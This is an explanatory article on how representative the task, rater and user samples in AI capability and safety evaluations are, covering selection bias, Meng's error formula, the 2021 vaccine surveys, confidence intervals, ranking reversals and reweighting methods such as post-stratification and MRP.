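# How representative are convenience samples in AI capability and safety evaluations?

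## What it means for an evaluation's sample to be representative

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, on a limited number of cases. The people who run it usually want to know about many more cases than they tested, so they treat the tested cases as a sample and the score as an estimate. Often the sample is whatever was easy to get, such as exam questions already on the web or volunteers from a nearby university. Statisticians call this a convenience sample, and survey researchers have argued over how to choose samples since the 1890s. The argument now matters for AI because governments and companies base decisions on evaluation scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk.

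A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish the task (answering these problems) from the phenomenon that people want to know about (multi-step mathematical reasoning). Suppose a model gets 95% of the items right. That is its score on those items, but it might also be an estimate of how the model would do on new problems by the same writers, on the problems that schoolchildren bring home, or on any multi-step arithmetical reasoning. The estimate could be about right for one of these sets of problems and badly wrong for another.

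Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American competition exam, as an example. The exam forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep hand arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that reused its questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

### Where the samples come from

Evaluators sample tasks, raters and users, sometimes all in one study. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, tasks come from a ready-made test dataset or from user input, and typical sources are older benchmarks and public code repositories. Raters judge answers where no answer key exists. Evaluators often recruit them through crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid jobs online, while Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing two models' answers, recruits them from its visitors.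 Users or other participants take part in studies that measure the effect of getting help from an AI system. Research on people has traditionally drawn on university students. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, cites a count in which 67% of the American studies in one leading psychology journal in 2007 used samples made up of psychology undergraduates.

The target population is all the tasks, raters or users that a claim is about. The pool is the accessible source from which the evaluator takes the sample. The standard illustration of the difference is a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which tried to predict the 1936 presidential election. According to *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, the poll's target population was that year's voters. Its pool was ten million people whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations.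 The magazine predicted the wrong winner, and Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, attributes much of the error to the upper-class slant of the list and of the people who replied.

In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Kalton lists four requirements for a perfect one: a complete list of the population, a design that fixes each member's chance of selection, a response from everyone selected, and weights that correct for unequal chances. Under these conditions, the estimate needs no assumptions about what the population is like. Surveys rarely meet all four, since lists have gaps and people decline to answer. Evaluators who sample tasks have a more basic problem, because a statistics office can start from a census, but nobody has a list of all the mathematics problems or programming jobs that a model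 might be given.

A convenience sample comes from whatever was easy to reach, and each item's chance of inclusion is unknown. Bean and colleagues, who found some convenience sampling in about four in ten benchmarks, distinguish it from targeted, criterion and random sampling. In targeted sampling, designers define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items within it, such as news sources with opposed opinions. In criterion sampling, they filter a larger set by stated rules. In random sampling, they also define a space but draw items from it at random. Bean and colleagues do not list quota sampling, which comes from market research. Interviewers must find a set number of men over 35 and a set number of women over 35, but choose freely within each quota. A benchmark with a hundred items per school subject, all taken from whatever exams were online, is built the same way.

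Designers combine these methods, but a careful final step does not make up for a careless choice of source. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, examines earlier benchmarks whose designers apparently filtered existing datasets. It argues that filtering does not fully solve the problem, because the designers still rely on the original datasets to capture the ability they now want to measure. Random sampling has the same limit. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that randomly sampled informal text from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and asked models to rewrite it as academic prose. Even if that text is a probability sample of Semantic Scholar, it is a convenience sample of all the rough drafts that people might give a model.

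### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller catalogued how people use the word "representative" in a series of papers that includes *Representative Sampling, III* (1979). They identified nine interpretations, according to *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009). In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), Chasalow and Levy traced the word's use into machine learning and concluded that it "can rarely stand alone". A writer has to say what the sample represents and in which sense.

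In one sense, a sample is representative if it is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true share. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted samples of this kind. No sample can match the population on every trait and every combination of traits, so in practice researchers choose a list of traits to match. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani, for example, picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts to balance their sample on seven variables from the 1921 census. Kalton reports that the sample matched the country well on the averages of those seven variables but often failed to match it on other characteristics.

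A different aim is coverage, the share of the population's categories that have at least one unit in the sample. A benchmark with ten tasks from each of fifty occupations covers all fifty, but it is a poor miniature of an economy in which some of those occupations employ a hundred times as many people as others. The two aims conflict for small groups. Chasalow and Levy mention test sets that Buolamwini and Raji call "user-representative", which have equal numbers from each subgroup of users. Equal numbers provide enough members of a small group to show whether the system works for them, but make the overall sample disproportionate.

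People also call a single case representative when they mean it is typical. The sociologists Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 book *Middletown* because they wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". But in the same book they called its homogeneous, native-born population unusual for an American industrial city. A demonstration of a model completing one "typical" office task has the same weakness, because it leaves out the variety among tasks.

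Other definitions depend on how the sample arose or how it is used. The statistician Hájek, whom Schouten and colleagues cite, calls a missing-data process and an estimation method jointly representative if together they yield the population value of a particular quantity. A sample can then be adequate for estimating an average pass rate but not for estimating anything else. Schouten and colleagues prefer to define representativeness as the "absence of selective forces". Writing $\rho_i$ for the chance that unit $i$ of a survey sample responds, they call the response strongly representative if $\rho_i$ is the same for every unit and the units respond independently. It is weakly representative with respect to a measured trait if the average $\rho_i$ is the same in each category of that trait. In a benchmark, the weak condition would hold for occupation if accounting tasks and nursing tasks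 had, on average, the same chance of being included. The strong condition would also require that, within accounting, tidy tasks had no better chance than messy ones. Researchers can test the weak condition but never the strong one, because nobody observes the same unit's selection repeatedly.

These definitions reflect an old disagreement about whether "representative" describes the sampling method or the sample itself. Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper made probability sampling the standard, applied the word to the method, so a representative method could still produce an unbalanced sample. Zhao argues that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, however the researcher drew it. Most evaluators who sample tasks have no full list of tasks to draw from, so they can only use Zhao's definition, which requires them to know which features are relevant.

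### Which claims need a representative sample

How much representativeness matters depends on the claim, and some claims don't need a representative sample at all. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a model that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That result would be much stronger evidence that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

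An average needs one. "The model fixes 60% of the bugs that professional programmers deal with" is a claim about an average over a population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the conditions for the simplest version. The score is the average error on the $n$ items tested,

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an item, $y_i$ its correct answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ on new items from the same distribution. The score approximates it if the items are independent of the model (its developers did not train it on them), if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Somewhat weaker conditions can suffice; a random sample from an underlying population can replace the independent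 draws, for example. But the whole formula refers to the distribution that supplied the items. If they came from a pool of bugs in popular open-source projects, a larger $n$ brings the score closer to the model's average on bugs of that sort. To get from there to all bugs takes a further argument, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call an extrapolation inference and which needs evidence of its own.

Showing that a model can do X does not require a representative sample. One success is enough, whether it comes from a convenience sample or a single hand-picked problem, if the model had not seen the solution, nobody supplied the hard step, the grader was right, and luck is not a plausible explanation. The most familiar threat to such evidence is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a contaminated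 model to a student who received the exam questions beforehand. A failure does not show that the model cannot do X, since another prompt or better tools might have changed the outcome. X also has to be as narrow as what the model did. One proof shows that a model can prove that theorem, but "can do mathematical research" is a claim about an average, because it implies success on a good part of what mathematicians take up.

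A sample can support a correct ranking or trend if it shifts every model's score by about the same amount. For example, an easy pool that raises every model's pass rate by ten points makes all the scores wrong but preserves the order of the models and the improvement from one year's model to the next. Two models stay in their true order as long as their errors differ by less than the true gap between them. There is some evidence that benchmarks often meet this condition. Salaudeen and colleagues cite work in which methods that raised scores on several benchmarks also tended to help on a new, real task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly accepts benchmarks for tracking progress and comparing models, while holding that they capture only part of what a model can do. The condition fails when the pool favours one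 model, most obviously one whose developers trained it on that pool. A trend is distorted in the same way if each new generation of models was trained on more of the test than the last.

To test a worst-case safety claim, a tester has to search for hard cases, however rare they are, because a random sample can easily miss them. If one request in 100,000 sets off a dangerous answer, a random sample of 1,000 requests will contain no such request about 99 times out of 100. In red teaming, as Carro and colleagues describe it, people often attack a model by trial and error to find strategies that make it misbehave. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* warns against equating average accuracy with fitness for high-stakes use, where the way a model fails matters as much as its mean score. A failure found by searching is real, but finding none is reassuring only to the extent that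 the search was thorough, and neither result shows how often failures occur. Estimating the number of dangerous answers per million conversations requires a representative sample of conversations, because that number is an average.

### Tests built around an ability

Some designers do not try to imitate real work because they think a well-made artificial item isolates an ability better than a realistic one. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models read invented conversations and answer questions about what each speaker believes. Few people do this at work, but a real office task would also require background knowledge and a particular output format, so if a model failed, the reason would be unclear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states the priority behind such designs: reliable estimates of capabilities are the goal, and benchmarks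 "only serve to estimate" them. Intelligence tests rest on similar reasoning, since their number sequences are not a sample of everyday tasks.

Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute. Chasalow and Levy quote one who accepts that opinion polls need representativeness but says it "is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study", because causal research is about how nature operates. Others argued that descriptive work is also science. In economics, Zhao reports, Gächter argued that any group of subjects, including students, can test a theory about behaviour that is supposed to be universal. The arguments against requiring representativeness all assume that the mechanism works the same way in tested and untested cases.

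That assumption is shaky for language models. A person who can add three-digit numbers can add five-digit ones, given time and paper, but the example of the calculator-free exam shows why nobody should presume this of a model. Bean and colleagues also note that models are sensitive to small changes in wording. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) borrows a rule from educational testing that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the domain. It therefore claims to report performance rather than underlying competence. An ability-centred test need not resemble a workplace, but its designer still has to sample the range of items that call on the ability. Bean and colleagues likewise describe test items as a sample from a much larger conceptual set. Anyone who later quotes the score as evidence about jobs needs separate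 evidence that it predicts job performance.

### When nobody has defined the population

Judging whether a sample is representative requires first deciding what it should represent. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined the phenomenon that their benchmark measures, and 52.2% of those definitions were widely accepted, so only about four in ten articles had a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness", which alignment benchmarks often try to measure, is among the phenomena whose definitions are contested.

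Even an accepted definition of a capability does not specify a population of tasks. "Multi-step mathematical reasoning," for example, leaves open which problems belong and how much each one counts. Similarly, an evaluator could weight programming tasks equally, by the hours they take, or by the damage a mistake would do. The same model would get a different average under each weighting, and no fact about programming determines which is right. An employer planning staffing has reason to weight by hours, while a security officer has reason to weight by damage.

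Choosing the population of tasks is even harder for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list in advance what people will ask for, and the requests change as the models improve. Claims based on a test also often come from people who did not build it. For example, a researcher may assemble a benchmark to compare training methods, and a regulator may later read the score as a measure of risk. Chasalow and Levy, writing about whom a decision process should represent, call the choice of population "a crucial decision but not an obvious one", and the same is true for tasks. Until someone chooses the population, nobody can work out which tasks a sample has left out or how far off its score is, even if the sample is made larger.

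## How selection causes error that a larger sample does not remove

Once someone has chosen the target population, the error in a sample's average has an exact formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote it as a product of three factors:

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N \;=\; r\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times s.$$

On the left, $\bar Y_n$ is the average outcome over the $n$ units in the sample, and $\bar Y_N$ is the average over all $N$ units in the population. On the right, $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. If a model passed every task or failed every task, $s$ would be zero and a single task would give the average. For pass/fail outcomes, $s$ is largest, at 0.5, when the model passes half the tasks in the population. $f=n/N$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and the middle factor shrinks to zero as the sample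 grows to include the whole population.

The remaining factor, $r$, is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, across the whole population. It is positive if the sample over-represents tasks that the model passes and negative if it over-represents those it fails.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome on unit $i$, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the unit is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The population average of $R_i$ is $f$, so the sample average equals the population average of $R_iY_i$ divided by $f$. Writing that average as $\overline{RY}$,

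$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{\overline{RY}-f\,\bar Y_N}{f}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}=\frac{r\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;s}{f}.$$

The last step uses the definition of correlation and the fact that a 0/1 variable with mean $f$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Cancelling terms gives Meng's formula, which holds however the sample was chosen, as long as outcomes are recorded correctly.

Under simple random sampling, $r$ is zero on average, and its typical size in any one sample is about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. Substituting this into the formula gives a typical error of about $s/\sqrt n$ when $f$ is small. This is the standard error, which does not depend on population size. Convenience sampling does not guarantee that $r$ is this small.

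### A benchmark worth twenty tasks

Suppose a benchmark takes 500 tasks from a population of 1,000,000, the model would pass exactly half of the tasks in the population, and $r$ is 0.005. The middle factor is $\sqrt{0.9995/0.0005}$, or about 44.7, so the error is $0.005\times44.7\times0.5$, or 11.2 percentage points. The measured pass rate is therefore 61.2% instead of the true 50%. The usual standard error for 500 tasks is 2.2 points, so a reader relying on it would think an 11-point error practically impossible.

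A random sample of 20 tasks has a standard error of 11.2 points. By that measure, the 500 tasks give an estimate about as accurate as 20 random ones would. Meng calls the size of this equivalent random sample the effective sample size.

Although the correlation in this example is only 0.005, tasks that the model can do were about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as tasks that it can't. Of the 500 tasks selected, 306 come from the half-million that the model can do and 194 from the half-million that it can't. Choosing tidy, well-specified problems could easily produce a difference that large.

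Now suppose the designers go back to the same pool and collect 5,000 tasks.

| | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the benchmark | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Error | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Usual standard error | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| $r$ | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Equivalent number of random tasks | 20 | 20 |

The error stays the same because the pool still overrepresents easy tasks to the same degree. The correlation rises because a larger share of the population has now been selected with that bias. If $r$ had stayed at 0.005, the error would have fallen to 3.5 points, but this would have required the 4,500 new tasks to come from a better pool, with a pass rate of about 53%, much closer to the true rate than that of the first 500.

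Nobody knows how many tasks most populations of interest contain, but the conclusion does not depend on the number. With ten million tasks and the same 500 on the benchmark, $r$ would be about 0.0016, and the error and the effective sample size would be unchanged. The effective sample size is roughly $s^2$ divided by the squared error, so it depends on how far off the benchmark is.

We can't calculate $r$ from the benchmark alone, because every task in it has $R_i=1$ and a correlation requires both variables to vary. Estimating $r$ requires an external reference. In his main example, Meng compared a large online survey with the votes in the 2016 American presidential election, and estimated $r$ at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. He calculated that with an $r$ of that size, pooled polls covering 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about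 as accurate as a random sample of 400. He sums up this "Big Data Paradox" as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on passively collected data, also concludes that collecting more data is a very inefficient remedy for poor sampling.

Size does help when a sample includes most of the population. At 80% coverage, the middle factor is only 0.5, so a company that tests a model on 80% of last year's support tickets will get last year's average nearly right unless the remaining 20% are very unusual. Benchmarks of general abilities cover a far smaller share of their target populations.

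### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Evaluators almost never learn the true average for the population they care about. Survey researchers could check their estimates against one in 2021, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three online surveys with those counts. Delphi–Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 in each wave, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000. In May, Delphi–Facebook overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14, while Axios–Ipsos was off by 4.2. If the CDC's figures were off by 5%, each of these errors would change by about three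 points. By the same calculation as for the benchmark, Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April was below 10.

Both large surveys used random sampling, but from incomplete lists. Facebook invited random samples of its active users. The Census Bureau drew its sample from the households on its address file for which it had a phone number or an email address, about 81% of them. People in both samples then chose whether to answer. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a fuller list of addresses and supplied tablets to people without internet access.

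Delphi–Facebook underrepresented adults with no more than a high-school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated. They made up 39% of the population but 21% of its respondents, even after weighting. Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race, yet it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Something else must have contributed to its error. If vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education, the survey had unmeasured selection. Bradley and colleagues suggest that politics and rural residence may have contributed.

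Surveys of vaccine uptake were also inaccurate in other countries. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found that a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a survey of about 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official rate, with a median error of 9.8 points. Seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, but most of the significant errors overall were overestimates, so correcting the later surveys by the error of the early ones would have made them worse.

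A sample that estimates an average very poorly can still be quite good for comparisons. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to a preprint of the American study, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the Delphi–Facebook survey they designed overestimated vaccination. They object to judging it by its national average, because they built it to detect local rises in illness and to compare places. By early May, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate agreed well with the CDC's (a rank correlation of about 0.8). They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states as accurately.

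Their reply also shows why $r$ is a poor measure of a data source's quality. In their simplified model, one half of the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to respond. A survey of this population gives 18% when the true rate is 15%, and 72% when the true rate is 60%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed. Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys overestimated both the level of vaccination and its rise.

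By the same arithmetic, the bias of a fixed benchmark can change as models improve. If the benchmark's pool favours tasks that models learn to do early, it will overstate progress for a while. The error must then shrink as models approach a perfect score on the whole population, because $s$ approaches zero.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that a gap between a survey and the truth may have nothing to do with who answered. The Axios–Ipsos poll asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" among the options, while the other surveys asked people directly about themselves. That wording could explain some of the difference between the surveys. Similarly, a faulty answer key can push a benchmark score away from an external reference even if the tasks are a perfect random sample.

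### What published error bars cover

On the plots by Bradley and colleagues, the confidence intervals for Delphi–Facebook are too narrow to see. Evaluators who publish error bars use much the same statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard formulas for language models. He asks readers to suppose that the questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" set of questions. For questions with right and wrong answers, the standard error of a score $\bar s$ on $n$ independent questions is

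$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Miller divides the variance behind this formula into two parts. One comes from the luck of which questions were drawn, and the other from randomness in the model's answers to a given question. Asking each question several times reduces the second part, while the first shrinks only with more questions.

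Neither part accounts for selection, because random drawing would make $r$ zero on average. When the questions came from a convenient pool, the interval applies only to further questions from that pool. The 5,000-task benchmark above would have a 95% interval of roughly 59.8% to 62.6%, which is sound for its pool but off by 11 points for the million tasks.

Even within the pool, the draws may not be independent. Some reading tests have many questions about each passage, and a single misreading of the passage may cause a model to miss several of them. Miller proposes treating each passage as a cluster. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

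How an analyst should cluster tasks depends on what a new sample would look like. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) works through the choice for SWE-bench, whose tasks are programming problems from a fixed set of code repositories. If a new version would keep the same mix of repositories, the analyst should resample tasks within each one. If tasks from one repository share features that raise or lower every model's results together, the analyst should treat the repository as a cluster. In some variants of SWE-bench, clustering by repository changed which models were in the leading group. Neither calculation applies to code unlike anything in those repositories.

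The wording of a question is also a sample, since each question is usually asked in only one of many possible wordings. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) tested seven small open models on eight benchmark tasks, using natural rewordings of each question. Some models scored systematically higher on the original wording than their average over the rewordings, and others scored systematically lower. Adding more questions written in the same style would not remove this difference.

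Many comparisons report gaps between models that could be due to sampling error alone, which the formulas do cover. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for Miller's methods, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

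People use benchmarks more often to compare two models than to score one. Selection can also make the worse model look better, even without sampling noise. Suppose programming work has two strata, short fixes and long projects, and each model's pass rate in each stratum is known exactly.

| | Short fixes | Long projects | Average, 80% short and 20% long | Average, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
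| Model A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |

Model A wins by four points if four-fifths of the tasks are short fixes and the rest are long projects, but Model B wins by five if the tasks are split evenly. The lead changes when two-thirds of the tasks are short fixes. An employer whose work is half long projects will therefore pick the wrong model if it relies on a benchmark in which four-fifths of the tasks are short fixes.

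Meng's formula explains the reversal if the outcome is A's score minus B's on each task. The benchmark overestimates A by 18 points and B by 9, so it shifts the average difference from −5 to +4. Selection does not distort the ranking if inclusion in the sample is uncorrelated with this difference.

Statistical tests do not protect against selection error. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the noise cancels. In his worked example, about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a three-point gap 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, A's four-point lead on the benchmark would usually be statistically significant, and a larger benchmark would make it more significant.

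This kind of reversal can happen only if each model is better in one of the two strata. If A were ahead in both, changing the mix of strata could not put B ahead, though a biased choice of tasks within a stratum still could.

Several studies have changed the mix of tasks or questions in real benchmarks to see how often the ranking of models changes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks with 55 models on its leaderboard. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) kept all the questions and gave them 100,000 random sets of weights. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places under about half of the weightings. On CNN/Daily Mail, a news-summarisation benchmark, models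 changed places in fewer than one case in 10,000.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared several strategies for selecting questions from a large collection. A typical model's accuracy varied across strategies by 3.4 points in English and 5 points in Korean. That is enough to reorder close competitors, although the study notes that the overall shape of a leaderboard can stay the same despite such shifts. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined families of models from the same developer. Changing the mix of questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, raised the average score of Google's Gemma models by 2 points, while changing the mix in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, lowered their average by half a point. An analyst therefore can't use the same correction for a model family on every benchmark.

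On this evidence, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of which model is better on a different mix of tasks, while a lead of twenty would probably remain after modest changes in the mix. Random weights are a rough guide, though, since no employer's work resembles a random weighting of ANLI. These studies also could only reweight questions already in the benchmarks. If a benchmark has no long projects, reweighting its questions cannot show that Model B is better at them.

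## What weighting, balance tests and bounds can establish

Evaluators who can't draw a random sample can compare their sample with an external reference, a record made independently of the evaluation, and try to correct for the differences. Every such correction relies on an assumption about untested tasks. To compare these assumptions, this section uses an invented benchmark with 400 software tasks and 100 tasks from other kinds of work. The model passes 280 of the software tasks (70%) and 40 of the others (40%), so it scores 64% overall. The evaluator wants to know what share of the whole American workforce's tasks the model would pass.

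The simplest method is to compare shares. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of American employment. If that is also the software share of the target, the comparison looks like this:

| | Share of benchmark | Share of target | Pass rate | Weight (target share ÷ benchmark share) |
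|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% | 7.6% | 70% | 0.095 |
| Other work | 20% | 92.4% | 40% | 4.62 |

The comparison requires only an accurate reference that uses the same categories as the benchmark. It shows that software's share of the benchmark is over ten times its share in the reference. The comparison alone doesn't show whether this imbalance affects the score, which it wouldn't if the model passed 64% of tasks in both strata.

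### Tests of difference

For a single trait such as occupation, an ordinary significance test can check whether the gap between its shares in the benchmark and the target is larger than chance would produce. But tasks differ in many ways at once, including length, wording and attached files. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test for this situation. The evaluator takes equal numbers of tasks from the benchmark and the target, labels each by origin, shuffles them and sets some aside. The evaluator then trains a classifier on the rest to guess each task's origin, and counts how often it is right on the tasks set aside. The test needs descriptions of target tasks but no record of how the evaluated model performs on them.

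If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing on average. A classifier's accuracy on $n_{te}$ held-out tasks then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n_{te})$. With 100 held-out tasks, an accuracy above about 58% would be significant at the 5% level. In the invented example, a classifier that knew only whether a task was software would be right 86% of the time. The evaluator can also look at the tasks that the classifier labels most confidently to see where the two sets differ.

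A result near 50% is much harder to interpret. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2+\varepsilon$. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate chance of detecting the difference at significance level $\alpha$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{te}}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 55%, this chance is only 26% with 100 held-out tasks, but 94% with 1,000. A small benchmark can therefore pass the test just by being small. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that classifier tests suit small datasets badly, because the tasks used for training can't also contribute to the test statistic. A more flexible classifier may spot subtler differences, but it needs more training data and so leaves fewer tasks for the test.

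With very large samples, the classifier may distinguish benchmark tasks from real requests only because benchmark tasks end with a full stop and real requests often don't. That difference probably has little to do with whether the model can do the tasks, though it could matter for safety tests if the model can use it to detect that it is being tested. A significant difference is a reason to look for its effect on the outcome, which the test doesn't measure.

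### Weighting the sample

Post-stratification gives each stratum its share of the target instead of its share of the sample:

$$\hat\theta=\sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h.$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of stratum $h$ in the target and $\bar y_h$ is the pass rate on the tested tasks in that stratum. For the invented benchmark, the formula gives $0.076\times70\%+0.924\times40\%$, or 42.3%, nearly 22 points below the raw score. Evaluators can weight raters by age or education in the same way.

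The estimate is right if the tested tasks in each stratum have the same pass rate as the stratum as a whole. The remaining error is $\sum_h W_h(\bar y_h-\bar Y_h)$, where $\bar Y_h$ is the pass rate of the whole stratum. Weighting can increase this error. A 10-point mistake in the pass rate for other work moved the unweighted score by two points, but it moves the weighted estimate by more than nine.

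Random error also grows, because the estimate now depends almost entirely on 100 of the 500 tasks. The estimate's standard error rises from 2.1 to 4.5 points, about the same as for 120 tasks drawn at random from the target.

Post-stratification on several traits requires the population share of every combination of those traits, which records often lack. Raking requires only the population shares for each trait separately. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on the first trait, does the same for each other trait in turn, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match.

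A sample can match the target's share of each trait and still have the wrong shares of their combinations. Suppose that in both the benchmark and the target, half of the other work is short and half is long, and half requires information from colleagues. In the benchmark, the four combinations are equally common. The model passes 60% of short solo tasks, 50% of long solo tasks, 50% of short tasks that involve colleagues, and none of the long tasks that involve colleagues, which averages to 40%. But in the target, all the short tasks are solo and all the long ones involve colleagues, so the true average for other work is 30%. Raking changes nothing, since each trait already has the right share. The overall estimate stays at 42.3%, although the true rate is 33.0%. If greater length and the need for colleagues' information had each lowered the pass rate by a fixed number of points regardless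 of the other, matching the separate shares would have been enough to get the right average.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each task a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the task's chance of inclusion. A task with a one-in-a-thousand chance then stands for a thousand tasks. For a convenience sample, the evaluator has to estimate these chances. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, trained a classifier to tell survey respondents from members of a model population. They weighted each respondent by the estimated probability of coming from the population divided by the estimated probability of coming from the survey. The classifier from the two-sample test can be used in the same way. If occupation is its only input, the weights are proportional to those in the table above, and the estimate is again 42.3%.

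*Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) states the main assumption behind these weights, that selection is uncorrelated with the outcome among units with the same measured traits. Each kind of task also needs some chance of inclusion, because no weight can make up for a $\pi_i$ of zero. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) combines the weights with a model that predicts the outcome. The resulting estimate is accurate in large samples if either the selection model behind the weights or the outcome model is correct. Both models rely on the measured traits, so combining them doesn't remove bias from selection on unmeasured ones.

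### Small and empty strata

Finer strata make it more plausible that the tested and untested tasks in each stratum are alike, but they leave fewer tested tasks in each. Suppose the 100 other tasks come from 20 occupations, with five tasks from each. If the model fails all five legal tasks, post-stratification estimates its pass rate on all legal work as zero.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, lets the strata borrow information from each other. A simple version with occupations and bands of task length is

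$$\Pr(y_i=1)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\alpha+a_{j[i]}+b_{k[i]}\right),\qquad a_j\sim N(0,\sigma_a^2),\quad b_k\sim N(0,\sigma_b^2).$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the model passes task $i$, $j[i]$ is the task's occupation, $k[i]$ is its length band, and $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. The analyst estimates a pass rate $\hat\theta_c$ for each combination $c$ of occupation and length, then averages them using the number of target tasks $N_c$ in each:

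$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_c N_c\hat\theta_c}{\sum_c N_c}.$$

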